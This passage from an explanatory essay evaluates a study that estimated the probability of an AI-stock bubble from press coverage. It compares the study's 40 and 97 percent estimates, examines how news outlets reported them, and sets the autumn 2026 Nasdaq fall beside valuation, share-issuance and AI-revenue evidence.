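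A probability of 97 percent requires a reading about 6.7 standard deviations above normal. If readings follow the bell curves, fewer than one bubble month in 100 million would have a reading that high, and *The Economist* has existed for only about 2,200 months. Real readings may be extreme more often than bell curves predict, but one month of articles still can't plausibly justify 97 percent if the index is only as accurate as its AUC of 74 percent suggests.

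Different weights don't explain the gap either. In the earlier invented example, two sets of weights gave readings of 1.5 and 2.7 for the same scores. If both are standard deviations above normal, the formula gives bubble probabilities of 22 and 46 percent. That is a big difference for a technical choice, but 46 percent is still far below 97.

### How several months could add up to 97 percent

Bubbles last, so a model can use earlier months as evidence about the present one. Suppose one model judges every month afresh, starting from 10 percent, while another starts from its conclusion of the month before. A reading of 2.4 multiplies the odds of a bubble by six, which takes both models from 10 to 40 percent in the first month. If the next month's articles are just as alarming, the first model gives 40 percent again. The second multiplies the odds by six once more and reaches 80 percent, then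 96 percent in the third month. (This ignores the small chance that the bubble has ended in the meantime.)

The two models' assessments of every article would then match, but their estimates would still be 40 and 96 percent. Something similar may have happened in the study, although press accounts don't describe this step.

The second model is right only if each month brings fresh evidence. A columnist who worried in July about the cost of data centres will probably still be worrying in August, for the same reason. If *r* is the correlation between different months' readings that has nothing to do with whether there is a bubble, then *n* equally alarming months are worth only

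n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. The table gives the resulting bubble probability when every month has a reading of 2.4.

| Correlation between months | After 1 month | After 3 months | After 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 40% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 62% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 47% | 50% |

With a correlation of 0.8, a year of alarming articles provides little more evidence than the first month alone. Financial journalists follow the same stories for months and read one another's work, so a high correlation seems more realistic than zero. Ignoring the correlation would make the estimate far too certain.

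A more accurate model could also justify the 97 percent estimate. With an AUC of 94 percent, a single reading 3.7 standard deviations above normal is enough for a probability of 97 percent, and about one bubble month in 14 would have a reading that high. Reporters attribute the 74 percent to the index without saying which of the three models produced it. If the dynamic factor model separates bubbles from normal months much better than the other two, its estimate deserves more weight than theirs. But the only published 94 percent is for the dot-com bubble, so using it for 2026 assumes that the AI boom is the same sort of episode.

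The 40 percent estimate is easier to defend on the published evidence than the 97 percent estimate. The higher estimate may be correct, but it depends on details of the model that journalists haven't reported.

The three models aren't independent, because they all rely on journalists' judgment of AI. If that judgment is wrong, all three models share the error. It would therefore be a mistake to settle the matter by a two-to-one vote or by averaging the three estimates, which gives 59 percent.

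### Whether 2026 is worse than 2000

A bubble probability is a model's estimate of how likely it is that there is a bubble, not of how overpriced shares are. 中财网 reports that the latest reading equals or exceeds the one at the dot-com peak, but this does not mean that shares are more overpriced now than they were then.

The ranking of 2026 above 2000 is also uncertain, because the 2000 reading comes from the archive that ends in 2013 and the 2026 reading comes from newer text. In the earlier example of a change of source, the new articles raised the index by 0.8 standard deviations although journalists were no more worried. Removing a shift of that size would lower the 97 percent to 94 with the formula above, or to about 85 with the steeper curve that goes with an AUC of 94 percent, which is below the 92 percent for 2000. The 40 percent estimates would fall further, to 24 percent even with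 the formula above.

The index also draws on coverage of markets in general, whereas the headline result is about AI. The Intellectualist describes the 97 percent as the chance that AI stocks were in a bubble, and Sputnik refers to a financial bubble "around" AI. Perhaps the researchers scored articles about AI companies separately. If they didn't, the model detected bubble language in general coverage and the researchers inferred that it was about AI shares. That inference is reasonable for 2026, but the 97 percent doesn't account for the chance that it's wrong.

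### From a bubble to a crash

None of the three figures is the probability of a crash, and none comes with a date. To estimate the probability of a crash from them, a reader also needs to know how often bubbles end in a crash within a given time.

Suppose a bubble has a one in 24 chance of ending in a crash each month, so that it lasts two more years on average. The chance of a crash within six months is then about 22 percent during a bubble. Suppose also that this chance is 4 percent at other times and that 10 percent of months fall in bubbles. The average across all months is then just under 6 percent, close to the study's historical frequency of 5.7 percent.

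Under these assumptions, a bubble probability of 97 percent implies about a 22 percent chance of a crash within six months, and a bubble probability of 40 percent implies about 11 percent. Even if the study's highest estimate is right, a crash by the following March was unlikely. The difference between the models' estimates also matters less than it seems, because it changes the chance of a crash only by a factor of two, and both chances are well above normal.

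These figures would be higher if the bubble were expected to end sooner. Falling share prices in the autumn might be a reason to expect that, but the September reading can't reflect later events.

### How the school and the news media presented the result

The paper's own wording is cautious. In the passages Wilkins quotes, Grotteria, Monteiro and Yannelis write that their method "warns of significant concerns about a financial bubble" and that current readings are at levels "historically... associated with bubbles". According to Techkoll, they reason that the rapid rise in the value of AI shares, together with heavy investment in data centres and computing equipment, raises fears that speculative expectations partly drive the prices. The word "partly" allows for the boom also being based on real progress.

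The London Business School article by Grotteria and Othen has a much stronger title, which tells readers to "expect major market collapse". The advice in its summary, that leaders should prepare for a crash, is easier to defend. A company with a one in five chance of losing its main source of finance within six months should prepare for that, just as a homeowner buys insurance against a fire that will probably never happen. But expecting a collapse means thinking it more likely than not, and the published estimates don't support that.

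The summary mentions the 97 percent and leaves out the 40 percent. Several news reports did the same.

The Russian site Лайфхакер published *Учёные подсчитали, насколько близко рынок ИИ подошёл к краху* (2026), whose title means "Scientists have calculated how close the AI market has come to a crash", but the researchers did not calculate this. According to the line under the title, a neural network estimated the probability of the bubble. This is only partly right, because the probability came from the statistical models.

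| Report | Gives the 40 percent estimates? | What it tells readers about a crash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sputnik | Yes | Crashes followed past readings above 40 to 50 percent |
| The Intellectualist | Yes | No figure measures the chance of an imminent crash |
| Techkoll | Yes | Identifying a bubble differs from predicting its end |
| 中财网 | No | Technology shares lost trillions after the 2000 peak |
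| Wilkins | No | The bubble may be imploding now |
| 24 Канал | No | The bubble will burst very soon |
| Лайфхакер | No | A crash may be happening now |

The lower estimates were easy to find before Wilkins's article appeared on 1 December. The Intellectualist had published them on 27 November, crediting the technology publication Computing, and Sputnik's Persian-language service had reported them the same day. Wilkins mentions the three models but gives only one result. 24 Канал and Лайфхакер, which both relied on his article, repeat only that result, so in all three reports the study seems to have a single answer.

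Coverage also became more certain as the story spread. The day after Wilkins's article appeared, 24 Канал ran an article with a headline saying that scientists had proved the bubble exists. The summary said the economists also predict when it will burst, but the article itself contains no such prediction from them.

Even the careful reports were presented in alarming terms. The Intellectualist's headline refers to mounting "Fears of a Major Market Collapse", and the line below it mentions the $5 trillion that investors lost after the dot-com boom. Sputnik's headline usefully puts "up to" before the 97 percent, and its article describes that figure as the most pessimistic estimate, not a scholarly consensus.

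### Louder than usual

Grotteria accepts that journalists always warn of trouble. He says the useful question is therefore "whether they are warning louder than usual", and that they are. This argument for taking the result seriously doesn't depend on the 97 percent estimate.

This is the best-supported claim about the present market in the coverage of the study. It follows from the finding that the press exaggerates all the time, it requires only a comparison with past coverage, and it is consistent with all three models. It does not settle whether the chance of a bubble is 40 or 97 percent, because either figure would be expected when warnings are unusually intense.

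Grotteria's comparison with "usual" warnings may be unreliable because the change of source after 2013 may have made earlier and later coverage hard to compare. Grotteria was also describing coverage in late November, when technology shares had already fallen. Journalists write more about bubbles when prices drop, so more intense warnings in November are weaker evidence of foresight than more intense warnings in September.

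### Other estimates of an AI bubble

Press reports of the study quote no outside economist who disputes its estimates, and the closest they come to criticism is Sputnik's remark about the lack of consensus. But other researchers have reached different answers using different methods.

Martin Wells and Abir Sarkar of Cornell University developed a statistical method to separate sustained bubble-like behaviour from short-lived volatility. According to Fingerlakes1.com's *Cornell study finds bubble signs in some AI stocks* (2026), they concluded that the AI sector as a whole was not in a bubble, though some companies showed patterns consistent with speculative overvaluation. The article appeared on 25 August, shortly before September, the month to which the 97 percent estimate applies.

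The two results are hard to reconcile if both concern the whole sector, but less so if a few companies account for most of the overvaluation. Journalists write most about the companies with the most spectacular share prices, so an index of press coverage could be very high even if most AI companies were reasonably valued. In that case, an investor with a broad technology fund would have less to fear than one who owned only the famous companies.

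The finance scholar Owen Lamont moved in the other direction. He previously thought there was no AI bubble, but 中财网 reports that he recently raised his probability that American shares are in a bubble to 70 percent. His estimate covers the whole American market, so it isn't a direct check on a figure for AI shares. He also raised it after Nvidia and the Nasdaq had fallen far from their peaks, so it is less useful as an early warning.

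## Judging the AI-bubble coverage of 2025 and 2026

On 8 October 2025 investors in London could read a Bank of England warning of a heightened risk that share prices would fall sharply, and a Goldman Sachs report arguing that the market was not yet in a bubble. The two views were compatible, because the Bank was assessing the risk of a large loss and Goldman was assessing whether prices had reached the extremes of past bubbles. According to CEIBS, Goldman's analysts estimated that share prices implied implausibly fast long-run growth in dividends, though slower than prices had implied in 2000 or during the Nifty Fifty boom in large American companies, which ended in the early 1970s.

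Experts kept disagreeing over the next year. Jeremy Grantham (2026), a founder of the fund manager GMO, wrote in *Valuing AI* in January that American shares had long been in "bubble territory". In the second half of the essay, Edward Chancellor, a historian of speculation, predicted very large losses for most investors. Also in January, Owen Lamont told *Fortune* that there was no AI bubble. On 6 October the Nasdaq Composite closed at a record 27,600, and Ulrike Hoffmann-Burchardi of the Swiss bank UBS expressed "strong conviction in the AI growth story", according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026).

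The table shows the Nasdaq's close at the time of eight such views, and its change by 20 November, near the bottom of the autumn fall, and by 4 December.

| Date | View | Nasdaq | Change to 20 Nov 2026 | Change to 4 Dec 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 Oct 2025 | Bank of England: risk of a sharp fall | 23,043 | −2% | +5% |
| 8 Oct 2025 | Goldman Sachs: not yet a bubble | 23,043 | −2% | +5% |
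| 28 Jan 2026 | Grantham and Chancellor: a bubble | about 23,860 | −5% | +1% |
| End of Jan 2026 | Lamont: no AI bubble | about 23,460 | −4% | +3% |
| 17 Aug 2026 | European Central Bank economists: a correction is likely | below 27,477 | −18% at worst | −12% at worst |
| 6 Oct 2026 | UBS: strong conviction in AI growth | 27,600 | −18% | −12% |
| 18 Nov 2026 | Lamont: 70 percent chance of a bubble | 24,430 | −7% | −1% |
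| 20 Nov 2026 | Most strategists quoted in *Fortune*: the fall will pass | 22,618 | none | +7% |

The August row gives limits because the Nasdaq set records on both 5 and 6 October, so every earlier close was below 27,477.

The price changes are identical for the Bank of England and Goldman Sachs, so they alone can't show which of them was right. The result also depends heavily on the end date. On 6 October 2026 the Nasdaq was 20 percent above its level on the day of the Bank's warning, and selling looked like a mistake. Six weeks later it was below its level on the day of the warning. By 4 December it was 5 percent above that level before dividends, while a savings account paying 4 percent a year would have returned about 4.6 percent with no risk.

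### The autumn fall

Chip shares fell first. By 19 October the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chipmakers, was about 24 percent below its June highs, CEIBS reports. By 2 November the Nasdaq-100, an index of the largest companies on the Nasdaq exchange, was 10 percent below its October peak, while the S&P 500 was down 4 percent, according to Econbrowser's *Nasdaq Correction* (2026). Technology shares dropped again after the American midterm elections. Almazora's *Markets plunge* (2026) attributed this to fears that the Democrats' gains would slow the building of data centres.

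On 20 November the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.3 percent, closing 18 percent below its level of 6 October. Nvidia fell 14 percent that day, after reports that the US markets regulator was examining its accounts. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026) put Nvidia's fall since its 6 October peak at more than 40 percent, and 이 (2026), in *뉴욕증시, 나스닥 5.3% 폭락...기술주 매도세 극심*, put it at about 48 percent.

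A rally soon reversed about a third of the index's fall. On 4 December the Nasdaq closed at 24,187, still 12 percent below the October level, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Investors usually call a fall of 10 percent a correction and one of 20 percent a bear market. By that convention, Nvidia's shares had been through a severe bear market and the index as a whole a correction.

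### Is the outlet louder than usual?

The study compares *The Economist* with its own past, and readers can do the same for any publication. Suppose a newspaper usually mentions a bubble in 6 percent of its articles about markets, with a monthly standard deviation of 2 points. A month at 11 percent is 2.5 standard deviations above normal and worth noticing. If a website's usual figure is 40 percent and its standard deviation is 10 points, a month at 45 percent is only half a standard deviation above normal and means almost nothing, even though the website mentions a bubble far more often than the newspaper does.

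Wilkins's 1 December article, which suggested that the bubble might be bursting "at this exact moment", does poorly on this check. It links to earlier Futurism articles about a crashing economy and an AI implosion worse than the dot-com bust. Regular readers of the site could have found a similar warning in many other weeks, so they learn little from this one beyond what it reports about the study.

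The check also works for individuals. Grantham's January essay coincided with his memoir, *The Making of a Permabear* (a permabear is someone who always expects prices to fall). The essay was restrained by his standards, because he wrote that the main signs of a bubble's peak, such as a collapse of the most speculative shares, were not yet evident. Lamont's answer changed from no in January to "70 percent" in November.

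An invented example shows why a warning from a forecaster who has changed their mind is stronger evidence of a bubble than one from a permabear. Suppose the chance of a bubble is 10 percent before anyone warns of one. A permabear who warns in 95 percent of bubble months and 90 percent of normal months raises that chance only to 10.5 percent. A more selective forecaster who warns in 60 percent of bubble months and 15 percent of normal months raises it from 10 percent to 31 percent.

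### Is it a warning or a report of a fall?

An article can be full of alarming words without making a forecast. *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'* (Lichtenberg, 2026), published in *Fortune*, described the events of 20 November, and its headline referred to panic and lost Nasdaq gains that had already happened.

A quick test is to cross out every sentence about past price moves and read what is left. In this case, most of the remaining opinions are reassuring. A Deutsche Bank strategist called the market "very oversold", and Chris Larkin of the broker E*Trade noted that only five of the 15 corrections from record highs since 1983 had become bear markets. Larkin meant to calm investors, but his figure implies a one in three chance of a further serious fall. That figure is more useful than the word "panic" because it is based on past prices.

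Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) reported that by 1 December the Nasdaq had risen almost 10 percent from its close on the day of the article. The rebound fits Mai and Pukthuanthong's finding that higher returns tend to follow talk of panic, though one rebound is weak evidence for it.

Grantham and Chancellor's essay passes this check. They published it when the Nasdaq was close to a record high, so they were not reacting to a fall.

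### How many people have reached this conclusion?

Financial journalists often quote the same analysts, which makes a view seem more widely held than it is. Luke Lango, who edits the newsletter *Innovation Investor*, appears in three of the reports on the autumn fall. On 20 November Lichtenberg quoted him as saying that money was leaving technology shares but not the market. On 1 December Xinhua quoted him as saying that sellers were "running out of ammunition". On 4 December, in Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as Tech Stocks Sink*, he called new revenue figures from OpenAI "arguably the worst news we've seen since the sell-off started".

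Readers of all three heard from the same analyst, whose mood changed with the news. The phrase "panic selling" also came from one person, Bénédicte Lowe of the French bank BNP Paribas, whom both Xinhua and *Fortune* quoted on the same day.

The OpenAI figures in the Kiplinger article also come from a single report, in *The Wall Street Journal*, but that doesn't make them less informative. If the figures are right, one report of a company's revenue is better evidence than ten columnists' reactions to it. Repetition is a problem mainly with opinions. If ten commentators' views have a correlation of 0.8, they count as only about 1.2 independent views by the formula used earlier for months of coverage.

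### How soon, and how large?

Wealth Professional's *Is the AI stock boom heading for a dot-com reckoning?* (2026) reports that economists at the European Central Bank expect a correction whether investors are being sensible or reckless. Sensible investors will pay a lot for a technology whose potential is very uncertain. But as other companies come to depend on AI, its failure would hurt the whole economy, so investors will demand a larger risk premium for holding shares.

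Prices then fall for the same reason as in a war scare. If investors start to demand 10 percent a year instead of 8 from a company with steady profits, its shares lose a fifth of their value even though the profit forecast hasn't changed. If investors are overconfident instead, prices will fall further, because profits will disappoint as well.

This argument is useful because it shows that a fall in AI shares wouldn't prove there had been a bubble. But the article's forecast has no date or size. It refers to a correction "when it comes" that "could be severe". Larkin counted 15 corrections since 1983, or roughly one every three years. At that rate, such a forecast has about an 82 percent chance of coming true within five years, with or without AI.

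The Nasdaq-100 entered a correction 11 weeks after the ECB research appeared. A reader could count that as a success if they took the article to predict a 10 percent fall within six months, but not if they took it to predict a collapse like that of 2000. Writers often don't specify what they are predicting or by when, so readers should write down their own interpretation before acting on a warning.

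### A smaller holding instead of a sale

In Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble*, Lamont explained that he was not predicting that the market had peaked. An investor can respond to an estimate like his by lowering the return she expects from shares and then deciding how much to keep in them. A standard formula, which the economist Robert Merton derived in 1969, gives the share of her savings to hold:

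share = (expected return − cash rate) / (risk aversion × variance)

Variance is the square of the standard deviation of returns. Suppose cash pays 4 percent, a Nasdaq fund has a standard deviation of 25 percent, and the investor's risk aversion is 2, which makes her fairly bold. If she expects the fund to return 12 percent, she should keep 64 percent of her savings in it:

(0.12 − 0.04) / (2 × 0.0625) = 64 percent

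If a warning lowers the return she expects to 8 percent, the answer becomes 32 percent, so she sells half. A more cautious investor would start with less in the fund but would also sell half. If the warning lowered the expected return by only 2 points, both would sell a quarter.

Whether an investor gained by treating Lamont's estimate as a signal to sell everything depended mostly on when the result was measured. An investor who sold at the close on 18 November had avoided a 7 percent loss by 20 November, had missed a 1.5 percent gain by 1 December, and was 1 percent ahead by 4 December.

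CEIBS recommends diversification to people who fear a bubble. One of its authors put his savings into a single internet company just after leaving school and lost almost all of them in the dot-com crash. If he had bought an S&P 500 fund instead, even at that bad moment, he would have gained about 400 percent by late 2025, or nearly 7 percent a year.

### What companies do with their own shares

Lamont has four tests for a bubble: overvaluation, widespread belief that prices will keep rising, a flood of new share issues and an inflow of new investors. In January he thought the market met every test except the flood of new share issues. He reasoned that company managers, who know their own businesses better than outsiders do, would be selling new shares if they thought their shares were overpriced, but they were buying shares back.

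By November this had reversed. By Lamont's count, American companies had issued $2.4 trillion more in shares than they bought back over the previous 12 months, after buying back $69 billion more than they issued in the 12 months before that. This evidence comes from what companies did, so it doesn't depend on journalists' habits. It also fits *Bubbles for Fama*, which found that share issues tend to be higher in booms that crash.

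However, $2.2 trillion of the total comes from SpaceX, the rocket company, which first sold shares to the public in June. Lamont's method counts a newly listed company at its full market value, even if its founders and early backers keep most of the shares. Without SpaceX, net issuance falls from $2.4 trillion (3.1 percent of the value of the American market) to $192 billion (about 0.25 percent).

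The rest of the new issuance came from the "Magnificent Seven", a group of the largest technology companies that includes Nvidia, Alphabet and Meta, which issued a net $276 billion. If the figures cover the same period, all other American companies apart from SpaceX still bought back about $84 billion more than they issued. Most managers were therefore not behaving as if their shares were overpriced.

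The large companies may also have sold shares because they need money for data centres. Meta has announced plans to raise nearly $98 billion from shareholders to help pay for AI. Lamont said he wasn't sure whether companies were issuing shares because prices were too high or because they needed the cash, and that it "could be both."

One of his conditions for becoming certain was a successful stock market debut by the AI company Anthropic. The day after his interview appeared, Anthropic began trading at a valuation of $1.4 trillion and rose 17 percent, then lost most of the gain the next day. It raised $81 billion by selling about 6 percent of the company, but Lamont's method would add the whole $1.4 trillion to net issuance. Another condition, a wave of hundreds of smaller debuts as in 2021, would be better evidence because one or two giant companies couldn't produce it.

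### Two price-earnings ratios that disagree

Valuation ratios provide a second check on the press coverage, but the two best-known ones gave conflicting results in October 2026. The S&P 500 traded at 19 times the earnings analysts expected over the next year, slightly below the five-year average of 19.8. Robert Shiller's ratio, which uses ten years of earnings, was 41, a level it had passed only around the dot-com peak.

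Both figures can be right. Together they imply that analysts expected the coming year's earnings to be about 2.2 times the average of the past decade. Shares were fairly priced if companies could sustain those earnings, but very expensive if earnings fell back to their old level.

Grantham suspects the latter. He argues that investors treat current conditions as permanent, so they pay the highest multiples when earnings are already at a peak. They paid 21 times record earnings in October 1929 and 35 times in March 2000. At the bottom of the slump in December 1974, when profits were depressed and likely to recover, they paid only 7.5 times earnings.

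Higher interest rates have also made share prices harder to justify. Lamont says that long-term rates, after inflation, rose by about one percentage point during the year. If investors want a return of 7 percent and expect dividends to grow by 4 percent a year, they will pay about 33 times the coming year's dividend, or 1 / (0.07 − 0.04). If they want 8 percent, they will pay only 25 times, about a quarter less. Even so, Lamont described the market as possibly overvalued but "not absurdly overvalued".

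GMO's own definition also relies on prices alone. It calls a market a bubble when its inflation-adjusted price is two standard deviations above the long-term trend. Grantham writes that GMO found over 300 such cases across all kinds of assets. In large developed stock markets, he writes, prices always fell back to the trend until the American peak of December 2021. The S&P 500 fell 25 percent in 2022, but the arrival of ChatGPT set off a new boom before prices reached the trend. The rule had worked in 1929, 1972 and 2000, but an investor who relied on it in 2022 missed the AI boom.

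### The case against a bubble

The best argument against a bubble is that AI companies are making a lot of money. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter it reported in November was $115.8 billion, 103 percent more than a year earlier and well above forecasts, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as Nvidia's post-earnings rally fizzles* (2026). In mid-October its shares cost about 18 times forecast earnings. Cisco, which sold the equipment that connected the early internet, cost more than 100 times earnings in March 2000. At 18 times earnings, a company earns its owners 5.6 percent a year even if it never grows again, so Nvidia's shareholders didn't need its profits to multiply as long as they lasted.

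Customers are paying for AI as well. In August 2025 the investor Harris Kupperman, a critic of the boom, used an estimate of $15 to 20 billion for the industry's annual revenue. By the end of November 2026, OpenAI's revenue alone was running at about $50 billion a year. The companies building most of the data centres are among the most profitable in history, and shortages of electricity and equipment make it hard for them to build too much too quickly.

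The weak point of this argument is that Nvidia's sales depend on other companies' spending. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta spent about $411 billion on data centres and other investments in 2025 and planned about $732 billion for 2026. If they cut spending back to the 2025 level and Nvidia's profits fell in proportion, its shares would go from 18 times earnings to 32 times at the same price. Nvidia's shares are cheap only if its customers keep spending, which they will do only if AI eventually brings in enough revenue.

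How much revenue would be enough? Kupperman assumed that data centres last ten years on average, that investors want a 20 percent annual return, and that 25 cents of each dollar of revenue is left after running costs. For $732.5 billion of investment, the sum is

(73.25 + 146.5) / 0.25 = $879 billion a year

The first number is a tenth of the investment, to replace equipment as it wears out, and the second is the 20 percent return. CEIBS compares this with an estimate of only $261 billion, based on figures from Boston Consulting Group. Kupperman's formula gives roughly the same answer if investors accept a 10 percent return and companies keep 56 cents of each dollar.

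OpenAI's revenue is less than a fifth of even the lower estimate, which covers one year's investment. Other companies' AI revenue narrows the gap, and much of the planned spending isn't for AI, but closing the rest of the gap would still take several years of fast growth. That is why the news on 4 December that OpenAI's revenue had barely changed in two months, and was nearly 20 percent below its internal target, mattered. Shares in the software company Oracle, which has a $300 billion data-centre contract with OpenAI, fell 9.5 percent that day.

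In the same Kiplinger article, Lango thought customers were probably moving to other suppliers, since Anthropic's revenue was still growing well. If so, the flat sales are a problem for OpenAI's shareholders rather than for the industry. Total revenue across AI companies is therefore a better test of the boom than one company's sales, and two flat months at OpenAI are not enough to reject the case against a bubble.

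### Can warnings bring prices down?

A warning that shares will fall could cause the fall if it leads investors to sell. *Fortune* published Lamont's interview an hour after the market closed on 18 November, and the Nasdaq lost 7 percent over the next two days, which might suggest that the interview caused the drop.

But the sell-off was already six weeks old, and Xinhua's *U.S. stocks fall for 4th straight day as AI sell-off deepens* (2026) had appeared before the interview. Investors also had more concrete reasons to sell. Besides the questions about Nvidia's accounts, they were worried about borrowing costs, and Nvidia's chief executive had resigned on 12 November, though he later returned. Xinhua's Chinese service also quoted Dan Ives, a technology analyst, as saying that Anthropic's debut had drawn a lot of money out of other shares. A week later the alarming London Business School article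 by Grotteria and Othen appeared, and the Nasdaq rose that week and the next.

Alan Greenspan's remark about "irrational exuberance" in 1996 is a clearer case of words moving prices, though only briefly. Economic Historian suggests that investors may be most sensitive when many commentators first start to warn of a bubble, and that investors stop noticing later warnings. If that is right, constant warnings have little effect, and only an unusual increase in warnings can move prices.

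Professional investors sold technology shares in the autumn of 2026. In a Bank of America survey in November, the net share of fund managers holding more technology than usual fell from 37 to 12 percent, the largest monthly drop since 2006. The survey doesn't show whether they were responding to warnings or to the fall in prices in October. *Crash Narratives*, by Goetzmann and his co-authors, found that crash stories affected the fears of individual investors but not those of professionals, so falling prices are the more likely reason.

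Warnings may have more effect through lenders. Data centres increasingly depend on borrowed money, and CEIBS cites a *Financial Times* estimate that AI companies and their suppliers issued about $466 billion of debt in 2026, up from $101 billion in 2025. In November SpaceX had to offer 8.3 percent interest to sell $32 billion of debt. Each extra percentage point on that amount costs $320 million a year. If alarming coverage made lenders demand higher interest, some data centres would never be built, Nvidia would sell fewer chips, and the coverage would have helped cause the fall it predicted. None of the reports shows that this has happened, and the general rise in interest rates explains at least part of the borrowing cost.

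Warnings can also prevent the crash they describe. If early articles persuade some investors to be careful, prices may rise less and later fall less, and the articles will look like false alarms. This could explain some of the excess in *The Economist*'s record, though nobody can know how many crashes were prevented.

### Institutions that have warned for years

The ECB's record shows the cost of acting on every official warning. The bank had been worried about share prices for 12 years, as the title of The Irish Times' *The ECB has been warning about expensive stocks since 2014* (2026) points out. The S&P 500 stood at 2,059 at the end of 2014 and at 7,297 on 4 December 2026, after the autumn fall, a gain of about 11 percent a year before dividends. It would have to fall by 72 percent to return to its 2014 level, so an investor who sold American shares then is very unlikely ever to be glad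 of it.

The ECB may still have been right to warn. Part of a central bank's job is to make sure that banks and pension funds could survive a crash, which it does best by warning of the danger before it becomes likely. The same warning can be good advice for a bank but bad advice for a saver, because if no crash follows, a bank that held more capital loses little, while a saver who sold all her shares may miss many years of gains.

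The August research deserves to be judged separately because it makes a specific argument about how AI spreads risk, one the bank's economists could not have made in 2014. The Bank of England's report of October 2025 is harder to judge. It came a year before the peak, and investors who sold because of it were no better off by 4 December than if they had stayed in the Nasdaq.

Private investors who warn too early can't wait as long as a central bank can to be proved right. Michael Burry bet against Nvidia in 2025 and closed his fund that autumn, complaining that his estimates of value were "not in sync with the markets". On 20 November 2026 Nvidia's shares reached their lowest price in a year.
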